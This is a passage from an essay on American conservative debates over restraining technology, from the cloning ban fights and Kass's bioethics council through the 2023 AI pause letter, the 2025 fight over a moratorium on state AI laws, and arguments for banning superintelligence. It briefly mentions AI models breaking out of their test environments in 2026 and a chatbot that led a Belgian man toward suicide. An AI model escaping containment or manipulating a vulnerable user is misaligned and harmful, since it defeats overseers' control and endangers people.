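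The deadlock continued after the council's report. PBS (2002) wrote that the split recommendation appeared to undercut Bush's push for a permanent ban, and Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002) reported that it had disappointed some conservatives. The White House kept asking the Senate to ban all human cloning. In February 2003 the House again passed such a ban, by 241 to 155 (Voteview), but that bill also stalled in the Senate.

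Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning to produce children, but Congress did not ban it. Cloning for research began with the same laboratory step, and conservatives insisted that any ban cover both uses, which supporters of the research would not accept.

### What actually held cloning back

No cloned child is known to have been born. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never released the genetic tests it had promised. The absence of a federal ban did not mean an absence of restraints, and the Congressional Research Service describes several:

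- *Money.* Since 1996 Congress had attached a rider to the health budget, known as the Dickey Amendment, that kept federal health funds away from research that creates or destroys human embryos. In 2001 Bush allowed federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed.
- *Federal regulators.* The Food and Drug Administration declared in 2001 that nobody could create a human being by cloning without its permission. Some legal scholars doubted that it had the power. It investigated a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia all the same, and the laboratory soon closed.
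- *State law.* By April 2006, 13 states prohibited cloning to produce children, and six of them also prohibited cloning for research.
- *Professional review.* A Harvard team that wanted to clone embryos for research needed more than two and a half years to get approval from eight boards at five institutions.

Attempts to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos also failed. Advanced Cell Technology, a small Massachusetts company, never grew a cloned embryo far enough to yield stem cells, and suspended the work for lack of money. Woo Suk Hwang, the South Korean scientist who reported success in 2004 and 2005, had made up his results. In 2007 researchers turned human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, which removed much of the reason to clone embryos. The council's majority had hoped for such an alternative, but a moratorium played no part in producing it.

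The limit on stem cell funding was the conservatives' clearest national success, and it depended on President Bush. The House voted 238 to 194 to lift it in 2005, and the Senate agreed by 63 to 37 in July 2006. Bush vetoed the bill, the first veto of his presidency, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009. He also disbanded the council soon after taking office, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*.

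### How AI differs

Few people wanted to clone themselves. Kass predicted this in 1997, reasoning that the procedure would be expensive and unreliable, would require repeated surgery to obtain eggs and many surrogate mothers, and would have to compete with "nature's sexier way of conceiving". AI companies have a huge number of customers, so restricting their products takes away something people already use.

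The would-be cloners of babies, who included a Chicago scientist, two fertility doctors who fell out with each other, and Clonaid, were also weak opponents. The companies at the frontier of AI are few too, but they are among the best funded in the world. They don't depend on federal research grants, so limits on federal funding, which worked best against embryo research, would hardly affect them. They also don't need approval from anything like Harvard's eight boards. Scientists had also largely sided with conservatives on cloning children. Wilmut said he would find it offensive, and the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisers, recommended a ban in 2002.

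Cloning had no real military value. Kass's list of the uses its supporters had imagined includes "special missions in peace and war" for sets of identical people, but no government seems to have pursued this. Armed forces, however, already rely on AI. Brian Boyd, a writer on religion and technology, notes in *Offloading Ourselves* (2026) that AI systems reportedly allowed Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran to choose targets much faster than American forces did in Iraq in 2003. The council's majority could accept that a few scientists might leave, but a government that expects a rival army to use AI will find such a loss much harder to accept.

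Cloning was also easier to define, because a legislator could prohibit one clearly understood act, putting a cloned embryo into a womb. The campaign still failed in the Senate because the first step toward a cloned child was also the first step toward a possible treatment. AI has a worse form of this problem, since the same model can help a scientist look for a drug and a soldier pick a target.

### A council for AI

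In November 2023, shortly after President Joe Biden issued a long executive order on AI, The New Atlantis published *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in which M. Anthony Mills of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, called for reviving Kass's council. Mills did not object to regulation as such, but he thought regulators could discuss whether a technology was safe and fairly used and lacked the vocabulary to ask which purposes it should serve. A council of scientists, philosophers and others could ask that, advise the president and publish its disagreements.

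Mills acknowledged the complaints about the original council. Some critics thought it had too few technical experts and too much groupthink, and the incoming Obama administration considered its aversion to consensus impractical. Others had accused it of imposing "theocratic" views. Mills expected an AI council to face the opposite charge, mostly from people who wanted the government to act more forcefully.

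No president has created one. In February 2026 AEI announced its own Council on AI Ethics, led by Mills, with 19 members including the writer Matthew Crawford, the political theorist Yuval Levin, the law professor Nita Farahany and an Air Force officer. Boyd wrote its founding document, "Offloading Ourselves", with contributions from two other members, and The New Atlantis published it that summer.

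Boyd begins with Kass. He takes the gut reactions of ordinary citizens as a starting point for ethics, and says that they "may provoke more than they prove". Then he works through three cases. A pastor admits that AI wrote his sermon. A prisoner in Louisiana, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, loses his parole hearing because of a risk score he can do nothing to change. A blind student at Notre Dame lives more independently with the help of delivery robots and an app that describes her surroundings. Boyd wants people to build AI like the student's and avoid AI like the score that took away the prisoner's hope.

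He takes no position on how fast companies should build them. He calls the trade-off between speed and safety vital but says it does not reach the deepest questions, and he leaves open how society as a whole should respond to AI. Kass, by contrast, expressed his horror at human cloning and called for a ban on it in the same essay.

One reason for the difference is that AI doesn't horrify people the way cloning did. Kass could say that almost nobody found the case for cloning compelling. Boyd expects some readers to find his examples exciting, and he cites a study in which evaluators rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of doctors' answers. Because reactions to AI are this mixed, Kass's rule that general horror shifts the burden of argument does not apply to AI as a whole.

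The rule may still apply to superintelligence. Compact wrote that "it isn't hard" to see how Boyd's arguments could support a ban, and noted that such deep reservations about AI were surprising from a think tank known for defending free markets. Boyd opposes the hope, common in Silicon Valley, that humans will merge with machines or be replaced by them. A ban would require the council to judge what society should do, which it has so far declined to do.

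If public unease is the evidence, there will be less of it each year as people get used to chatbots. Kass thought this had happened with cloning, because thirty years of movies, cartoons and jokes had softened people up to the idea. Boyd himself says it is hard to know what to do about the unease except wait for it to fade. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist who welcomed the document in The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, thinks there is no going back once a social technology is in wide use.

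## From the 2023 pause letter to the 2025 fight over state AI laws

The first widely noticed call to pause AI came from outside conservative politics, but its organizers cited human cloning as a precedent. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. Besides human cloning, a footnote listed inheritable changes to human genes, experiments that give germs new abilities, and eugenics as technologies that society had already held back. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures.

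The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, a condition Hooker would have recognized. Nine days later, the organizers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. No major AI company agreed to the pause.

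### Conservatives who backed a pause

Few conservatives took up the idea, and some who did thought six months far too short. Peggy Noonan, once a speechwriter for Ronald Reagan, wrote "Pause it for a few years" in *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, her Wall Street Journal column the week the letter became news. She worried less about the machines than about the people making them. The companies that built the internet were now writing the moral rules for AI, and she thought their record disqualified them. Facebook, for example, had known that Instagram was harming some teenage girls and had changed almost nothing. She wrote that consciences "have to be formed by something" and that after forty years she still could not tell what had formed those of the people at these companies.

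Noonan's argument is a good reason to take decisions away from those companies but a weaker reason for a pause, since the same people would be in charge when the pause ended unless the "World Congress" she half-jokingly proposed had taken over. RealClearMarkets' *Contra Peggy Noonan, There Are No Business "Gods"* (2023) replied that nobody stays on top for long in a dynamic economy. Apple's initial public offering in 1980 was the biggest since Ford's, and less than 17 years later the company was close to bankruptcy. That is true of companies, but a technology can easily outlast the company that introduced it.

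Brad Littlejohn, who applied Hooker and Burke to AI in 2026, supported the pause in *Let's put AI on pause*, a May 2023 column in the Christian news magazine WORLD. He called it "the essence of conservatism" to see that the pace of change matters as much as its direction, a point Polanyi had made about the enclosures. He wrote that the leaders of a church or school introduce even urgent changes slowly so that people have time to adapt.

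Littlejohn also questioned whether a chatbot can be held responsible for harm. A Belgian father of two had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot that convinced him his existence was a threat to the climate. People often put down a dog that kills a man. A psychologist whose bad advice leads to a suicide can lose his license and can try to make amends. "Can Bing lose its license or do penance?" Littlejohn asked of Microsoft's chatbot. Microsoft, at least, can pay damages or withdraw the product, but this works only if some law lets a family sue or lets a state punish the company. Two years later, Congress nearly stopped the states from enforcing many such laws.

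### The workers' argument

The most radical proposal came from Michael Cuenco, an associate editor of the journal American Affairs, in "We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I.," an essay Compact published on 28 April 2023. He took the title from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humans rose up and destroyed all thinking machines. Cuenco wanted a peaceful version, carried out by law before machines took over much of the economy.

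In Cuenco's view, voters in both parties had lost faith since 2016 in free trade and constant disruption, and were turning to reshoring (bringing factories back to the United States), industrial policy and limits on immigration. These policies help workers by making employers need them. An employer who can no longer move a job to Mexico, or hire an immigrant to do it more cheaply, has to offer an American a decent wage, unless software or a robot can do the job. Cuenco asked what the point was of protecting people from globalization if automation would soon threaten the same jobs even more mercilessly.

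Suppose a tariff brings home a factory that would have employed 1,000 people, but machines now do 80% of the work. The town gets 200 jobs. The country still gains a more secure supply of whatever the factory makes, but a politician who promised 1,000 jobs has mostly failed to deliver them.

Cuenco expected AI to hurt office workers first, but he warned manual workers not to take pleasure in this, because later machines might take over trucking and warehouse jobs. He hoped the common threat would lead to a truce between the classes, and he wanted democratic socialists, economic nationalists and populist conservatives to unite against the unrestricted spread of advanced AI.

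The policy he proposed went well beyond the open letter:

- National codes would say which AI each industry could use, and companies could no longer decide alone to introduce disruptive automation.
- The more general, open-ended and human-like a system was, the less the codes would permit it. Preventing AGI would be an explicit goal.
- Existing data analysis, specialized systems for laboratories and factories, and military AI would stay legal.
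- The codes should be politically difficult to loosen.

Cuenco accepted that this might reduce productivity but thought mass displacement would be worse. A harder problem is that he exempted specialized AI in factories, arguing that a country rebuilding its industry will need it, so his ban would protect accountants better than the machinists whose jobs reshoring would bring back. The ban would also need strong trade barriers, since foreign firms that used AI freely could undersell American firms that did not. He suggested international standards covering trade, but only briefly.

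He wrote before anyone could show mass job losses from chatbots, and he answered this by quoting "an English parliamentarian" who said that preventable evils can't be demonstrated until they have happened. The parliamentarian was Enoch Powell, in his 1968 speech against immigration. The line describes the difficulty fairly, but it would justify acting on any feared evil, so the case still depends on how likely the job losses are.

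### Conservatives and libertarians against a pause

Peter Franklin, writing in 2023 for ConservativeHome, a British site for supporters of the Conservative Party, considered the same danger to jobs but rejected a halt. He thought a thinking machine adaptable to many tasks was the kind of irreversible change that should make a conservative careful, but that stopping abruptly at the first sign of trouble would be equally unconservative.

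Franklin recalled a 2018 conversation in which Ben Shapiro, a conservative broadcaster, asked Tucker Carlson whether he would restrict driverless vehicles to save truckers' jobs. Carlson said he would do it "in a second!" Franklin agreed that conservatives would have to choose between jobs and productivity if AI ever destroyed more work than it created. He did not expect that soon, because computers had so far increased the demand for knowledge workers. He also argued that a truck that needs a human driver one percent of the time still needs a driver, and he suspected that most office jobs likewise needed a human for a small share of the work. The truck example looks weak now that driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but his general point, that machines take over tasks sooner than whole jobs, has held up better.

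He supported regulation, arguing that developers should have to design systems that contain their own failures and that Britain could attract business by writing the best rules in the world. But he thought a halt would be self-defeating because Chinese researchers "would pause briefly to laugh in our direction" and carry on.

Libertarians objected to asking for assurance in advance. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Ronald Bailey (2023) wrote that the signatories were demanding nearly perfect foresight, which humans lack. He cited failed predictions, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate of three-to-one odds against humanity surviving the century and the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Bailey argued that people learn by trial and error, and that OpenAI was doing this properly by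 releasing weaker systems first.

Russell's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. He gave humanity a 25% chance of surviving, so its survival favors someone who had thought survival certain by at most four to one. If humanity had died out, nobody would have been left to record that he was right. Ehrlich is a fairer example, because people would have survived to record the famines he predicted. Trial and error works when people can repair the errors, and the result of the earlier worked example about waiting depended on that condition. Bailey also took comfort from GPT-4 reasoning only when someone prompted it, but the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 had much more freedom to act.

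Three members of a U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, from two free-market institutes and the centrist Brookings Institution, made a more practical case against a pause in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*. At the Cleveland Clinic they had heard about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and they feared that a pause would delay such advances. They thought that civil rights law, consumer protection and the power to recall defective products already covered much of the danger. But they described the letter as a call to freeze both AI research and deployment. The signatories had not asked for a general freeze on research or any freeze on existing products, so hospitals could have kept using AI to detect strokes. The proposal would have delayed any medical gains from models larger than GPT-4 by six months.

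### Letting communities choose

In the summer of 2024 Brian Boyd, who later wrote the founding document of AEI's council, proposed a different approach in *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis. "Amistics" is a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* for the choices a culture makes about which technologies to live with. It comes from the Amish, who judge each new tool, from roller skates to engines, by whether it fits their rule of life, and whose communities can reach different answers.

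Boyd objected to both AI companies and their fiercest critics for claiming to decide for all of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, had written in Time magazine that the world should shut AI development down. Boyd replied that neither he nor his readers were in a position to do that, so the demand distracted them from choices they could make. Parents can agree to keep their children off smartphones, which is much easier when the children's friends don't have them either. A school or congregation can decide what it wants people to learn to do themselves. Boyd also suggested that developers build separate AI models for separate traditions, such as an Orthodox Jewish one and a classical liberal one.

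Boyd's approach suits technologies that a community can refuse, but refusing a technology doesn't always protect a community from its effects. An Amish farmer without a tractor still sells his corn at a price that other farmers' tractors have pushed down, and a town that bans chatbots from its schools will still feel the effect if its largest employer replaces its staff with AI. Boyd recognized some of this problem and made an exception for autonomous weapons, which he thought governments should ban outright. Elsewhere he relied on American federalism and the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, under which decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them. That works only if the lower levels have the legal power to decide.

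### The alliance of investors and pro-family conservatives

Several of the executives whom Noonan distrusted stood behind Donald Trump at his second inauguration in January 2025. The tech right soon benefited from supporting him. The Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade* lists David Sacks's appointment as the White House's "AI czar", the reversal of the Biden administration's AI rules, and Stargate, a huge data center project.

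On 29 January, the religious journal *First Things* published *A Future for the Family*, a statement by social conservatives. Littlejohn was one of its five authors, and the signatories included Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, and Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah. They welcomed "dynamic innovation" and did not call for a halt to AI development, but they opposed technologies that undermine human goods, including AI sexual companions. They asked the government to favor tools that make workers more skilled over tools that replace them, and to balance the pace of automation by paying for retraining in the worst-affected industries.

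In a speech at AEI on 24 February, Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the technology industry and the family should form a formal partnership against an overbearing state (The New Atlantis, *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*). She thought AI could give every child a patient tutor and make it easier for parents to work from home. Ari Schulman, the magazine's editor, pointed out on stage that social conservatives had spent fifteen years treating technology companies as the villain. Boyle answered that they worried too much about digital products and too little about biotechnology. One of the replies that The New Atlantis commissioned called her contrast between family and state "an artful dodge."

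Other religious conservatives were more hopeful. R. R. Reno edits First Things, the journal that carried the family statement. In his essay there, *A New Fusionism*, he announced the arrival of a combination of social conservatives and what he called right-wing progressives. The name recalled the Cold War alliance of free-marketeers and traditionalists. According to Religion Watch's *Uneasy marriage between high-tech and religious traditionalism?* (2025), Reno also warned of trade-offs in working with people such as Musk and Andreessen, who believe that technology can overcome the limits of matter.

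### The House votes to halt state AI laws

The alliance faced its first serious test within three months. On 22 May the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included the ten-year halt to state AI laws. The halt covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems" and applied to laws already in force as well as new ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that shortly before the vote the drafters limited the halt to systems in interstate commerce and exempted state laws with criminal penalties. It would still have overridden laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah, and more than 1,000 pending bills, by the law firm Goodwin's count in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation*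 (2025).

Marjorie Taylor Greene, who later fought the provision, had voted for the bill without knowing that it was there. Littlejohn followed the fight in WORLD's *A fundamental split among Trump supporters*, published that August. He opposed the halt, but he set out the reasons for it fairly:

- Fifty different sets of rules could slow American companies in a race with China.
- AI is so complex, and reaches into so much of life, that only federal regulators are likely to write good rules for it.
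- California and New York tend to set technology rules that the rest of the country ends up following, so without a federal rule conservative states would live under progressive ones.

The last of these is the most interesting for conservatives because it is an argument about self-government. If California's rules shape a model that Texans use, leaving the matter to the states puts Texans under rules they had no vote on. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the halt for countering what he called a "divisive, race-based AI agenda" from California Governor Gavin Newsom.

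Opponents replied that states learn from one another's experiments and that Congress could too. Dan Knodl, a Republican legislator in Wisconsin, told the state politics outlet Pluribus News that Congress should not "put handcuffs on the laboratories that the states are." Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had worked at Google for five years, called a decade "a lifetime in technology."

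Pro-family groups worried more specifically that courts might read "automated decision systems" to include almost any algorithm, and so strike down some two dozen state laws that make pornography sites check users' ages. The Supreme Court had just upheld those laws.

Owen Yingling, whose essay in Compact used Voegelin against AI utopians, added that Republicans had often regulated new technologies. They had restricted employers' and insurers' use of genetic information, the collection of children's data online, and foreign investment in sensitive industries. All of his examples were federal laws, though, so they show that Republicans can regulate but are little evidence of who should do it. Yingling's remedy also relied on federal action. He wanted the halt to expire after two years, which would force Congress to write its own rules. He estimated that AI models were doubling in scale every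 nine months. At that rate they would grow about sixfold in two years and about ten thousandfold in ten.

Federalism works best when the effects of a law stay within the state that passed it. A Tennessee law that protects country singers from imitations of their voices mostly governs the use of Tennessee singers' voices. A California law on how companies train models affects everyone, because a company is unlikely to train a separate model for each state. A careful bill could have reserved the regulation of training for Congress and let the states regulate how AI is used. The House text treated both kinds of law alike and put no federal rules in place of the state laws, so it would have created uniformity mostly by removing rules. Vice President JD Vance told a podcaster that he "could kinda go both ways on this".

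### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

Microsoft and Meta made the halt a top priority, and Sacks and another White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The Senate's Byrd rule limits budget bills to budget matters, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who leads the Commerce Committee, turned the halt into a condition on broadband money. His version was much weaker than the one the House had passed. It would only have kept states that regulated AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

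On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the pause on state AI laws from the budget bill. They represented states from Alaska to South Carolina, many of which had already passed AI laws, as Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) noted. Republican attorneys general and state legislators also objected. Parents whose children had died did too, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. On Steve Bannon's program *War Room*, the lawyer Mike Davis called the measure an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists."

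Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had long campaigned for children's safety online, agreed with Cruz over the weekend to cut the halt to five years and exempt certain state laws, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Pro-family groups feared that the new wording would give companies' lawyers even more grounds for argument. On Monday 30 June she abandoned the deal, telling MeriTalk that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress had passed a children's safety law and a privacy law. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, then moved to strike the provision. At about four the next morning the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

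The 99-1 vote made Republicans look more united than they were. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision, after blaming China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* contrasted that list with the many Republicans he left out. Littlejohn describes senators rushing to join the winning side once the outcome was clear. Until then, no Republican had wanted to be the one who sank the president's bill.

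The vote was not for slower AI either, although people who wanted that had sided with the large majority. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators were defending their states' existing laws and others worried about losing popular internet grants. The governors wanted to curb the worst abuses of AI "while also encouraging its growth", according to their letter, quoted by CIO Dive. Some of the dissenting Republicans mentioned jobs, according to The Markup (2025), but their other complaints were about deepfakes (convincing fake videos of real people) and states' rights.

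### The defense bill and the executive order

The White House kept trying to override state AI laws. Its AI plan of July 2025 proposed cutting funds to states that stifle AI, and Trump said he favored overriding state laws if a federal framework replaced them. In November House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Hawley, Greene and Sanders objected again, according to a news report that the blog spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. Bloomberg Government reported that Governors Cox and DeSantis also objected. On 26 November a group of House members wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the defense-bill plan and a draft executive order with the same aim. The letter is on the website of Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat.

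After Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. Because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them, reviving the funding threat in Cruz's provision without a vote in Congress.

### Why the alliance failed

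In June 2026, John Ehrett declared the alliance over in The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, whose full title dates both its start and its end to 2025. He wrote that technology companies were getting what they wanted from the administration, while social conservatives watched access to abortion pills expand, online gambling spread and the White House repeatedly try to stop states from imposing even mild limits on AI.

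Ehrett calls the collapse "inevitable" because the two sides disagree about what a person is. Conservatives hold what the economist Thomas Sowell called a "constrained vision". In Ehrett's version, a person has a finite body and a finite life, is born into a particular family and raised in a particular place, and learns from these limits what technology is for. Silicon Valley tends to see limits as obstacles. The allies could overlook this disagreement during the crazes for virtual reality and the blockchain, which faded without changing society. They could no longer overlook it with AI, because AI offers knowledge without elders and mastery without practice.

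Ehrett considers one attempt to reconcile the two, *The Technological Republic*, in which Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of the data company Palantir argue that the industry should serve the nation in fields such as defense and medicine. He finds this appealing but self-serving, because almost anything can pass for the national interest, and in practice companies have used the phrase to justify doing whatever they want.

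There are good reasons to believe him. Reno had noticed the same disagreement in February 2025, before the alliance had broken down over any issue. Littlejohn wrote that August that one side looks to human nature for guidance while the other hopes to transcend it. *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025), in the traditionalist-right magazine *Chronicles*, called the arrangement an "alliance of expedience" full of contradictions.

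But calling the split inevitable is too strong. Writing about it in City Journal, Corbin Barthold, a defender of technology, pointed to the fusionism of the early 1960s. Libertarians and traditionalists also disagreed about what people are for, yet they worked together for decades because both opposed communism and the left. Disagreement alone therefore does not explain why the recent alliance collapsed in about a year.

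Barthold expected hostility from the left to hold the new coalition together too. In *Tech Progress in Weimar America*, a post on his own site, he explained that he wrote the essay because he did not want Republicans to turn against AI. He was right that the halt "went too far" without federal rules to replace state ones. But hostility from the left has not united the coalition on AI, since a populist who dislikes the AI companies can now find allies on the left, including Bernie Sanders.

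The 2025 dispute also looks more like a failed bargain than a clash over human nature. Blackburn's conditions were a children's safety law and a privacy law, and companies could have accepted both without changing their minds about what a person is. Littlejohn said there was a good case for regulating AI federally. In the September 2025 column *The right's looming war over AI*, he still expected conservatives to watch the administration for signs of a commitment to a human future, which suggests he had not given up on the alliance. Congress did not meet Blackburn's conditions. The White House published its own framework in March 2026, but many child-safety advocates thought its protections for children were too weak, according to Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell in *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids from AI Threats*. A new pro-family coalition announced that it would spend at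 least eight figures that year to get stronger ones.

Ehrett's best evidence concerns work. He once heard a prominent investor praise the flood of small businesses that AI would create, and asked him afterward what kind he meant. The investor looked puzzled, then said AI replacements for call centers. Ehrett thought of a single mother of three who loses her call-center job and needs another immediately to feed her children. Child safety laws would do nothing for her. The family statement of January 2025 had at least called for retraining money and some control over the pace of automation, but Ehrett says the people driving AI policy still cannot or will not say what displaced workers are supposed to do. Cuenco made the same argument in 2023, and the issue would divide investors from wage earners even if they agreed completely about human nature.

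## The conservative case for banning superintelligence, 2025

Some people on the populist right went beyond supporting state regulation of AI and wanted to stop AI itself. In mid-2025, while the Senate was debating a halt to state AI laws, Steve Bannon told his *War Room* audience that AI would be "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history". "It must be stopped," he said, according to Salon. He called the heads of the AI companies the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", though he named only three: Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He accused them of wanting money and power, and of wanting eternal life because they did not believe in the Judeo-Christian West.

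Joe Allen, who writes about AI and religion and has appeared on Bannon's show, told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant the horsemen literally. He thought Bannon was speaking more literally when he called transhumanism, the aim of remaking human nature through technology, a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit. In the Gospels this is the one sin that God does not forgive, so a person who believes the charge has no reason to weigh AI's benefits against it.

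Bannon also had a rival to attack in Musk, whose rocket company, SpaceX, he had recently urged Trump to nationalize. And he may have been taking AI companies' sales pitch at face value. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu told Salon that talk of superintelligence helps these companies raise money and win prestige, though he also thought AGI might arrive sooner than he had once expected.

### Geoffrey Miller's five claims

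Bannon gave little argument for his demand. In September, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, supplied an argument at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which drew about 1,200 people. He wanted governments to shut down all development of superintelligence, worldwide and immediately. He posted the text on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

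Miller argued that superintelligence would be disastrous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He put survival first but noticed that audiences often seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so his other four claims assume that humanity survives and the companies get the future they hope for.

The claim about survival assumes that nobody will learn to control a superintelligence before somebody builds one. Engineers train a modern AI model, a network with more than a trillion adjustable numbers, rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. Miller said that reading these numbers aloud would take a person about 130,000 years. He argued that because nobody understands how they produce the model's behavior, nobody knows how to keep its goals in line with human interests. He said that most AI safety experts put the chance of extinction at 20% or more, and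 that his own estimate was well above 50%.

This claim does depend on superintelligence, since an AI able to defeat all of humanity would have to be far more capable than present models. A skeptic can answer that people who already fear AI are the most likely to become AI safety experts, so their estimates are a poor guide to what a neutral person would conclude from the same facts. Many engineers at AI companies know the technology just as well and keep building it. These are good reasons to doubt the 20% estimate, but much weaker reasons to go ahead, because extinction is irreversible and even a chance far below 20% would justify waiting.

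Miller's evidence on education comes from AI that students already have. He said that they use it to cheat in every class and that he had gone back to paper-and-pencil tests in the classroom. Banning superintelligence would not stop this cheating, and his own remedy seems to work without a ban. He also worried about future AI tutors. He admitted that they could be superb teachers, but he expected the companies to train them in "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values" and so gain control over what the next generation believes. This assumes that parents and schools will have no choice of tutor. If they can choose, Brian Boyd's proposal of separate models for separate traditions would address much of this worry.

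### Work and the comparison with immigration

Miller addressed his argument about work to people who want tighter immigration controls. He said the administration was guarding the country's geographical borders but seemed oblivious to an "invasion by alien intelligences" through its digital ones. He argued that a few superintelligences could copy themselves until there were billions, which would take Americans' jobs without marrying, worshipping or assimilating.

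Miller's comparison of AI to immigrants is weaker than the argument it introduces. Immigrants make their own plans, buy groceries, and raise children who may grow up as American as anyone else's. A company owns an AI model and decides where to use it, so in the labor market the model is closer to a machine than to an immigrant. The comparison gives listeners who don't share Miller's hostility to immigration no reason to fear AI, and those who do share it may favor AI instead. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* (2025) welcomed robots that pick fruit and programs that write code because they would free the country from its dependence on migrant workers.

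Miller's argument depends on defining AGI as an AI that can learn any job as well as a capable person. Such an AI can also learn whatever new jobs economic growth creates faster than people can retrain for them. So he thought economists were wrong to expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they had after earlier technologies.

An economist can reply that people may keep working even if AI is better at everything, as long as computing power is scarce. If an hour of computing earns $500 designing drugs and $30 keeping a shop's accounts, its owner will use it for the drugs and leave the accounts to a person. But if computing becomes so plentiful that an hour costs $2, the bookkeeper has to compete with that price. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast companies can build chips and power plants, which Miller leaves out when he describes AIs multiplying into billions.

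AGI would be enough to cause the unemployment Miller describes. A law that banned only machines smarter than every human would still allow it.

He also doubted the promise that AI companies would fund a universal welfare state. He put the cost at $20 trillion a year, about $59,000 for each American, and asked whether the companies would pay it for generations. He said husbands would no longer be breadwinners and every child would become a ward of the state. His claim about families is overstated, since retired couples stay married without wages. But his question about payment is serious. Governments can force companies to pay taxes, but a government that got nearly all its revenue from a few companies would find it hard to overrule them.

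### Marriage and the false god

In his argument about marriage, Miller assumed that people would come to prefer AI partners. He thought a superintelligent companion would know everything about its user, share every interest and simulate every emotion, so no human would seem worth marrying. He gave no figures to support this. A skeptic might answer that many people want to be chosen by someone who could have refused them, which an AI built to please cannot offer.

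Companion chatbots already exist, so this worry does not depend on superintelligence either. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the White House's July 2025 AI plan, said Musk had lost the right's goodwill when his chatbot, Grok, began offering sexual companions, according to Tina Nguyen's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (The Verge, 2025). A legislature could restrict such products without limiting research on more capable models. Miller does not object to narrow AI for matchmaking, and he is chief science advisor to Keeper, a start-up that uses AI to match people who want marriage and children.

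Miller's last claim was that superintelligence is a false god. He said most American AI developers are Bay Area atheists with a "god-shaped hole in their souls", which they fill with faith in a coming machine. Some speak of summoning a "sand-god", so called because silicon chips are made from sand. Miller warned that it would offer no real love, mercy or salvation but might still demand to have no rivals. Voegelin had made a similar complaint about political movements that promise heaven on earth.

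The claim rests on what the builders believe, and their beliefs do not show that what they build is dangerous. A Christian can safely use a medicine that an atheist invented. At the same conference, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, agreed that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in AGI, but he still thought Americans should build and use AI. Only superintelligence could have anything like the powers Miller attributes to the false god, but the charge of idolatry already applies to anyone who hopes for one. That charge may be reason enough for a believer to refuse to take part, but it is much less useful for persuading a legislature whose members hold many faiths or none.

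### Should people shun the builders?

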